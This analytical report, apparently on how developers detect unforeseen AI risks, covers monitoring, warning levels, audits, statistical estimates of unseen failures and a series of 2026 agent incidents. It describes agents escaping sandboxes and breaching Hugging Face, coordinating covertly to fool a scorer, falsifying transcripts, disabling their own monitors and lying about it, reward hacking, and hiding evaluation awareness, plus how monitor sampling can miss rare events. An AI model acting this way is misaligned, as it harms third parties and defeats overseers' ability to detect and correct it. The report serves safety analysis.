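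The filter makes the work manageable, but it can also remove an unfamiliar problem before anyone sees it. A monitor instructed to look for particular behaviours will mostly flag those, while one instructed to flag anything unusual will give people more false alarms to read and the filter more to remove. OpenAI has tried to get some of the benefit of monitoring earlier by simulating deployment on its internal coding traffic to forecast misbehaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites this work.

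Incident reporting relies on people to notice what the monitors miss. An employee who sees a model do something odd can report it without knowing what kind of risk it poses. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they studied describe channels for such reports, some anonymous, but no way for the person reporting to learn what happened next. People who never get an answer may stop reporting. For imminent threats, California's SB 53 shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to the authorities from 15 days to 24 hours, but those documents don't name who is responsible for meeting the 24-hour deadline.

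Warning indicators are meant to turn scattered events into a judgement about whether the danger is growing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed their method from intelligence agencies, which decide beforehand what signs would precede an attack and then watch for them. Their seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. They set out a baseline and five warning levels:

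| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Normal operation, with none of the signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more signs together, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
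| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm on a large scale, or a system successfully pursuing its own objectives with effects that spread |

Some of the conditions in each description are alternatives, so a situation can reach a level without meeting all of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies today, but they write that each of the seven signs has appeared in experiments, academic research and real use, which by their definitions rules out levels 0 and 1.

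The scale could help officials agree in advance on what to do at each level. It is less suited to risks that nobody has listed, because the lower levels count only the seven signs. If a model developed a dangerous behaviour that matched none of them, the warning level might not rise until there was measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that "unknown unknowns" dominate the risk. They also warn that by level 4, the systems concerned may already be in wide use.

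Developers could reduce this gap by monitoring their own controls as well as the AI's behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much agent activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions there are to the sandbox rules and how old they are. If one of these measures gets worse, that is a warning even if no model has misbehaved. For example, if the amount of AI-written code doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, problems in that code become harder to catch. Because some of these numbers could help an attacker, the researchers suggest that developers publish only summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence.

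### Whether someone has to imagine the risk first

All five methods need some human imagination, but they need it for different things.

| Method | What people must think of beforehand | What can still surprise them | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops and threat maps | The risk, or the pieces of it | A combination of ideas that nobody had alone | No detection rate |
| Open-ended red teaming | What would count as bad behaviour | The behaviour itself | An automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |
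| STPA | The losses to avoid and the controls in place | The cause of a control failure | Additional hazards found, mostly outside AI |
| Blind audits | The flaw, by those who plant it | The flaw, for those who look for it | From 1 of 5 models classified correctly to all 5, depending on the exercise |
| Monitoring, reports and indicators | What to flag, except where people report anything odd | Events that no test reproduced | Depends on the incident, since nobody knows the total |

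A developer worried about unforeseen risks should probably put less weight on workshops than the frameworks do, and more on STPA and open-ended searches of real models. The methods also work better together, since an STPA diagram can show a red team where a small failure would do the most damage, and the red team's strange findings can reveal connections the diagram left out.

All of these methods require somebody to recognise a bad result. In the benefits office described earlier, a red team would find no bad behaviour and a monitor would have nothing to flag. STPA could help, because an analyst would ask what information the officials receive and whether they could act on it in time. But the analyst would ask this only if they had counted the decline of the officials' own skills as a loss.

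### Shared blind spots

Using several methods gives less protection if the people behind them think alike. Apollo built its threat map partly from scenarios published by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Fabien Roger co-wrote both the framework by Campos and colleagues and Anthropic's sabotage audit, and contributed to the discussions behind the warning levels. Samuel Marks of Anthropic worked on AuditBench, the sabotage audit and the British sandbagging exercise. In a small field, it makes sense for good researchers to work on several projects. But when three reports all describe the same danger, or all leave it out, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if their authors have been reading and advising one another.

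Automated methods can share blind spots when they rely on related models. In AuditBench, a Claude model wrote the example conversations that planted many of the flaws, and another Claude model looked for them. In the sabotage audit, the models under investigation and one of the models that graded their behaviour were all variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Claude models tend to miss a certain kind of flaw, they may neither plant it nor find it, and the detection rate will look better than it should. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest accident scenarios for their hazard analysis, and warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

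Researchers may agree about scheming because it is a real danger, so shared ideas aren't always a weakness. A team that ignored their work to stay independent would waste time rediscovering what they had found. Outsiders can also lack the knowledge to tell a serious fault from a harmless oddity. The practical problem is adding different perspectives without losing expertise.

Developers can look for unlisted risks by testing each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic says that OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models. Because both companies work in the same field, the exchange probably corrected for each company's habits more than for assumptions they share.

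Blind audits could test those shared assumptions more directly. So far, AI researchers have mostly chosen flaws that their own field worries about. An organiser could ask fraud investigators or hospital safety staff to choose others, have engineers plant them, and compare how often auditors find each kind. If auditors did much worse on the flaws chosen by outsiders, developers would know that their current detection rates are too optimistic, and would have some examples of what their auditors tend to overlook.

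## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were detected

During 2026, AI agents at several developers got out of test environments, entered other organisations' computers or interfered with the software monitoring them. Because nobody had planted these failures, they show how long real misbehaviour goes on before anyone notices, which a blind audit can't show. Comparing each incident with the risks its developer had already written down also gives a rough test of the developer's foresight.

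| Incident | When | How it came to light | Time until the organisation running the agents knew | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face caught the intruder; OpenAI made the connection later | 9 days | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it | Less than four months | 30 July |
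| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | Six to eleven weeks | By November |
| Unsanctioned behaviour in 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute | By mid-September | An alert | Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert | By mid-September |
| Six cases of misbehaviour in OpenAI's training and tests | From October 2025 | OpenAI disclosed them | Possibly months | 16 September |
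| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | OpenAI's monitors | 15 minutes | Late September |
| Two OpenAI agents weaken or remove monitoring | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI disclosed it | At most 17 and 14 days | 20 October |

The times aren't strictly comparable, because the British figure starts at the alert and the others at the event, and several are only upper limits. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* gives Anthropic's breaches one sentence. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces them to misconfigured evaluations. Cases involving Google and Meta models also occurred in tests run by Irregular, an outside testing company.

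OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour the company observed in the previous six months, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* dates the earliest of the six OpenAI cases to October. If both are right, that case went unobserved for more than four months.

The table leaves out far more episodes than it includes. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a late-September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of them. The ones that became public also aren't a random sample, because a company that an agent breaks into may notice and complain, while no such victim exists when an agent quietly does poor safety research.

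### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains the most complete record of how any of these incidents was detected. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment with no direct internet access. They got out of the environment through a shared service that supplied software packages.

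- **12 May.** In a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own.
- **26 May.** Agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw both the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
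- **5 July.** The agents' activity had brought the service down. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and started a new message board. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.
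- **17 July.** OpenAI had read Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in. It contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July.** A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents' activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had no apparent link to Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

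Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Its tools and staff picked up signs of trouble three times in the six and a half weeks before the break-in, so the failure was mostly in interpreting them.

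Each response made some sense on its own. When a model is taking a hacking test, an alert about hacking looks like the test working as intended. A compromised server is a familiar problem, usually solved by rebuilding it. But on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were talking to one another or why it mattered. Another team had already seen the notes in May, and on-call staff had seen the message board eight days earlier. In the terms introduced earlier, the danger was "known to others" within the same company.

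Hugging Face did better than OpenAI with less information. It caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published a disclosure without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Hugging Face had the big advantage that nobody was supposed to be breaking into its systems, so any sign of an intruder was cause for alarm. OpenAI's staff had to distinguish permitted hacking from forbidden hacking.

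### Detection after July

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the July tests. When the company later replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded system switched on, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. The article adds that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI believes that responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

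That belief is hard to reconcile with the timeline in the technical report. Agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert 30 minutes later would have given three days' warning rather than 30 hours. OpenAI may be counting from the night of 9 July, when an agent that had broken out of its test machine got past the network controls. By then, other agents had taken control of a customer's application at an outside cloud company. The replayed alert might still have protected Hugging Face, but it would probably have come too late to protect that customer.

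A replay is also an easy test, because the people who improved the monitors knew what had happened. The incident on 20 September was a harder test. A model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, much faster than the nine days it took in July. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. The incident was another escape to the internet, which OpenAI had spent two months preparing to catch, so the fast detection is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a kind of misbehaviour the company has never seen.

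OpenAI can also stop models faster now, cutting off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). But nobody gives that command if the alert never arrives, and in October two agents interfered with the alerts. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not done so.

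OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It had no satisfying explanation and couldn't yet say whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The cause matters a lot for retraining the models but less for detection, because the security team gets no alert either way. Agents that write and configure a company's software can reduce monitoring during ordinary work.

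Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the new system's first layer of classifiers can catch unknown forms of misalignment, so it sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to a more thorough reviewer. If each unflagged transcript has an independent 5% chance of selection, the chance that at least one of *n* is reviewed is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 95% for a behaviour that appears in 59 unflagged transcripts, but only 5% for something that happens once, like the removal of a monitor on 6 October. The sample is therefore much better at catching repeated behaviour than rare events, and the reviewer still has to recognise the behaviour as a problem.

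### Whether the frameworks had listed these risks

Most of the incidents look like a kind of containment failure that developers had foreseen, though not in this form or on this scale. The next table compares the incidents with the frameworks described earlier as a test of this view. "Measured" means the developer had tests and a threshold for the risk.

| Incident | Listed and measured | Listed but not measured | Apparently absent |
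|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hacking skills | Undermining safeguards | Separate agents organising themselves |
| Anthropic's three breaches | – | A model causing harm on its own, which Anthropic named in 2023 | A faulty test set-up that exposes real organisations |
| Medicare portal | Hacking skills | Long-range autonomy | – |
| Google and Meta models in Irregular's tests | – | Loss of containment (Meta); undermining human control (Google DeepMind, with an exploratory level) | – |
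| September escape | Hacking skills | Undermining safeguards | – |
| October monitoring failures | – | Undermining safeguards | Agents weakening their monitoring as a side effect of a task |

The UK AI Security Institute isn't in this table because it tests other organisations' models and has no developer's framework.

The hypothesis fits the break-ins and escapes fairly well, since OpenAI's 2025 framework had already warned about models getting past isolation and monitoring. It fits the October cases less well, since those were failures of monitoring. At least two of the six cases from September also had little to do with containment. In one, a model wrote 27 summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore its developer. In another, models concealed mistakes and made up missing historical data.

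It may also be wrong to call a risk "foreseen" just because it is on a list, since listing it helps only if that leads to a check. In July, OpenAI's list included "undermining safeguards", but the relevant monitors were off.

The company blamed the incidents partly on weak security controls and partly on models that had advanced faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable. Even when a developer has identified a risk, it may prepare too late if it underestimates how fast models will improve.

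### How about 1,200 agents came to work together

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains the strongest candidate for a real surprise. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. For the investigation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

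OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. In OpenAI's own evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that couldn't do their task looked for a way to cheat and, while looking, found traces of other agents.

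The agents then divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things no agent could have managed alone.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they inferred from a paper about the test that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most of their later work went into fooling that check, and the investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never implemented the check, so an assessor who had asked in advance what agents could gain by attacking Hugging Face might have correctly concluded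 that they would gain nothing.

OpenAI gives a simpler account, in which the agents were looking for solutions to steal. The difference affects what a developer should do. Better protection for answer keys would help prevent theft, but it wouldn't stop agents that attack a third party because they are wrong about how they will be graded.

Nothing in the frameworks quite anticipated self-organised groups of agents. Meta's threat scenarios all involve a single model evading evaluation or monitoring. OpenAI's Research Categories include a model colluding with the models that monitor it, but not many agents working on separate tasks. Barrett and colleagues had left interactions between several agents out of their hazard analysis to keep it manageable. For the people who write frameworks, such groups may well have been an unknown unknown in early May, until an OpenAI team saw the notes on 26 May.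 By July, only the groups' scale and ambition were new.

OpenAI later found some of the causes in its training. It had taught models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI looked for this evidence only after the attack, although it had existed before.

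The two reports also differ on whether records of the agents' actions were falsified. The investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places, so that an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. All the examples they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a record separate from these transcripts. If they don't, some of the evidence in a future incident could be false.

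The independent investigation covered mainly 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the list of missed warnings comes from the company's own account. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data did not include a small part of the activity.

### An alignment failure or a security failure

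Many AI safety researchers regard the incidents as a warning about alignment. They see the agents' behaviour as the root problem and expect it to get harder to contain as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. Findings from the investigators and OpenAI support this view. The investigators found that agents joined the attack even though their reasoning identified it as outside their task. OpenAI found that training had rewarded cheating and that models probed their surroundings more as one training run went on. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

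However, the behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise computers outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of its coding product. The July agents are therefore a poor guide to how agents will behave for customers. But in research, developers run tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, so a few could still cause trouble even at a rate 100 times lower.

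In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) regard the incidents as primarily a security problem, because known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI had not used them. They don't think control is solved, but they expect extra investment in it to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. They also reject the assumption that rogue agents bring an endless list of dangers, and say developers and governments should identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend against those.

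The July record supports their claim about known methods, but it gives less support to the idea of working from a list. Even these two careful writers on AI risk left out the setting in which most of the year's serious incidents happened, which was the building and testing of models. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise at that stage, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly cyber capabilities could improve.

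Kapoor and Narayanan also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, which gives society time to respond. The agents in July were clumsy enough to crash the service they depended on and leave tens of thousands of messages behind. But such mistakes give people time only if somebody realises what they mean, and OpenAI saw signs of them for weeks without understanding them. The public heard about the break-in because the victim was competent and open.

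### Whether detection has fallen behind

Verma (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers moved quickly to contain agents after the summer, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI capabilities. Containing and controlling agents both depend on being able to see what they do.

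The September escape is the best evidence against her view, because detection worked even though containment failed. The October cases support her view, because part of the detection system disappeared without any escape. The fairest conclusion is probably that OpenAI became much faster at detecting behaviour it had already seen, while its ability to recognise new behaviour remains largely untested. None of the published times measures how long staff take to understand an alert that doesn't fit a known pattern, which was the slowest step in July.

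### Whether OpenAI had crossed its own threshold

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, several AI safety experts argued that its models had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which the Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development. A model can reach this level by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, writes that a model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

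OpenAI's technical report strengthened the experts' case a month later. It says that agents found previously unknown flaws and successfully attacked "hardened production environments" without human direction. But the agents relied partly on credentials that others had left exposed online, which weakens that case. Tyler Johnson, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported a Critical rating, but accepted that its wording leaves room for dispute. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the ones in this attack qualify.

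The framework also rates models, while this attack involved hundreds of agents sharing what they found. If a group can do what one agent can't, it isn't obvious whether the threshold applies to the group or the single agent. This ambiguity only partly excuses OpenAI, because its report attributes the main chain of steps into Hugging Face to a single agent, though agents had been sharing credentials and techniques throughout.

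Critics also asked whether OpenAI had applied the safeguards its framework requires at the lower level, High. In February, the company had argued that its safeguards against misaligned models in internal use were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. Johnson replied in July that models that had worked independently for days clearly had that autonomy. But long-range autonomy was one of OpenAI's Research Categories, with no threshold of its own, so no agreed measurement could have triggered the safeguards before the attack.

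OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the Critical standard. On 25 July, the day her article appeared, the company stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack.

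## What test results can show about risks not yet observed

Before an incident, a developer has to judge a model mainly from tests, and in most tests nothing dangerous happens. Ecologists, codebreakers and software engineers have used various methods to estimate how much they hadn't seen, and four of these are simple enough to work out by hand. The four methods can give numerical estimates of unseen failures, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for AI models.

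### A clean record and the rule of three

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never fails. A rare failure could easily have stayed hidden. If the model fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean record became too surprising, and they usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

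(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If people then use the model 10 million times, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 10,000 failures, though the real number could be zero. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million runs without a failure.

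The rule assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of them, the bound rises to 3 / (d × n). If d is 80%, then 3,000 runs with no observed failures are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 800, or 12,500 failures in 10 million uses.

It also assumes that every run adds new information. Testers rarely write 3,000 different scenarios. If they write 100 and run each one 30 times, and the model does much the same thing on every run of a given scenario, they have about 100 independent observations. The bound is then 3%, thirty times weaker.

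### New kinds of failure and the Good–Turing estimate

Testers who have already seen many failures may want to know whether more kinds are still to come. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once in n runs, then

P(the next run shows a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n.

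If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 500 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 12 / 500, or 2.4%.

To see why this works, we can treat any of the 500 runs as the last one. Its failure would have been new only if no other run had shown the same kind. If each run shows at most one kind of failure, this is true of exactly 12 of the 500 runs.

The method can estimate the probability of failures nobody has imagined, which most methods can't do, but it doesn't show what those failures are or how much harm they would do. The estimate is also rough. A count of 12 could easily have been 5 or 19 by chance, so anything from 1% to 4% is plausible. It applies only to the next run, or perhaps the next few hundred, because the chance of finding a new kind of failure changes as testers discover more of them.

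This estimate depends on how staff sort failures into kinds. If they reclassify the 12 oddities as four kinds seen three times each, the estimate falls from 2.4% to zero without any new tests. Staff should therefore choose their categories before they look at the results, which is hard to do for failures they have never seen.

### Two teams and capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method for bugs. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, then

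total number of flaws ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m.

Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If its 15 flaws are also half of all flaws, the total is 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain unfound. If the overlap had been 7 instead of 10, the estimate would have been about 43 flaws, with about 15 unfound, so a small difference in the overlap can change the estimate a lot.

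The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 60 flaws. Each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 16 flaws, and about 10 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 26. Since the teams have found about 22 flaws between them, they would conclude that about 4 remain, when the actual number is about 38.

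A large overlap can therefore mean that two teams have found nearly everything, or only that they look in the same places. The second explanation is quite likely for AI auditors who read the same papers and use related models, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

### Planted flaws

An organiser who plants 10 flaws in a model and sees auditors find 8 can estimate that they detect 80% of flaws. If they also find 16 real ones, the estimated total is

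16 / 0.8 = 20,

so about 4 real flaws remain. Ten planted flaws are very few, however. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which puts the total anywhere from 16 to 36.

This calculation holds only if real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, the success rate for the hardest planted flaws averaged about 22%. If real flaws were that hard to find, the same 16 discoveries would suggest a total of about 72. The audit doesn't show which success rate applies to real flaws.

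### The limits of testing very reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Their threshold is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software meets this threshold takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy and 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

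In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish that such software has a very low failure rate. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions outvote a faulty one. Voting gives very low failure rates only if the versions fail independently, and proving that they do would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. In an earlier experiment, separately written programs had failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

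Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a long clean record. For somebody who starts with no strong opinion, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will last another t hours is roughly

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. Anyone much more confident than this must have other grounds, such as a mathematical proof or the record of very similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such grounds are usually strong enough to support extremely low failure rates.

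Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and repeat tests cheaply. Testing against a target of one failure in 10,000 short tasks requires 30,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible. Long tasks are harder to test in bulk, and thousands of one-hour runs reveal little about what an agent does on its third day. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use.

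### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The rule of three treats all clean runs alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast rare failures. A model has some probability of giving a harmful answer to any given prompt. Testers can often estimate this probability even when it is far too small for the answer to appear in testing, for example by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful text.

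The method concentrates on the riskiest prompts in a sample. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts. Based on extreme value theory, the highest score should rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Testers fit a line to this trend in a small sample and extend it to larger ones.

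Suppose p is the chance that a prompt produces the harmful answer, and −ln p for the riskiest prompt is 20 among 10 prompts, 14 among 100 and 9.8 among 1,000. These invented figures fall by 30% with each tenfold increase in prompts. If the pattern continued to a million prompts, −ln p would be about 3.4, and the riskiest prompt would have a 1 in 29 chance of producing the harmful answer, compared with 1 in 18,000 for the riskiest of the first 1,000. If −ln p fell by 25% instead of 30% with each tenfold increase after the first 1,000 prompts, the chance would be 1 in 62.

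Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Most of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of what they later measured, but some missed by more. If a forecast of 100 failures in 10 million uses is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. That range is wide, but it is more informative than the rule of three, which after 3,000 runs without a failure allows anything from 0 to 10,000 failures in the same 10 million uses.

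The method works only if somebody specifies the harmful behaviour first, because testers can't calculate the probability of an answer they haven't thought of. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same mix as the sample. It is therefore a good tool for known but rare failures, but almost useless for failures nobody has specified.

### How AI models break the assumptions

All these calculations treat tests as a fair sample of use, but a failure rate depends on the test as well as the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on an unfinished benchmark for reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 4.1% in 25 scenarios from the testing company Gray Swan. These figures could both be right, but a developer that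 had used only the Gray Swan scenarios would have underestimated the rate on the other benchmark by a factor of about seven, and real use may resemble neither test.

A clean record also doesn't show how a model will behave in conditions that testers left out. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview did not sabotage research unprompted. But when testers started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly, Verma and Tkeshelashvili write. No number of clean runs of the unprompted test would have shown how high that rate could be. Similarly, tests of single agents can't rule out what a large group of agents might do together, as OpenAI discovered in July.

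Some audits search deliberately for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to look for them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records. Because the agents are looking for failures, they find them much more often than a random user would. Their audits are good for showing that a failure exists, but the number of failures they find is not an estimate of how often failures occur in use, and Good–Turing doesn't apply to the results without adjustment.

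New versions cause a different problem, because the test record describes an earlier version. According to OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *openai shares some alignment problems*, an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods showed unwanted behaviour in limited use that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI rightly wrote new tests based on what it saw, but they cover this behaviour and not whatever the next change in training brings. A developer could give an old record some weight after a minor update, but nobody has a reliable way to tell which updates are minor.

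### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research saw more often in Muse Spark than in any earlier model, undermines these assumptions most seriously. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study of how well models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts, about half of each kind. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where people scored 0.996. But all the models guessed "test" too often. If a model suspected a test everywhere, it would behave the same in tests as in real use, which would make its test results a better guide to real use.

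Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting how often a model mentions a test can therefore give a very misleading trend.

Anthropic examines its models' internal activity as well as their output. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that, by Anthropic's measurements, Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated that it might be in a test, without its output mentioning this, in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. The figure rose in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy, and coming across unethical information. The tests are therefore weakest in the scenarios that matter most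 for loss of control, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

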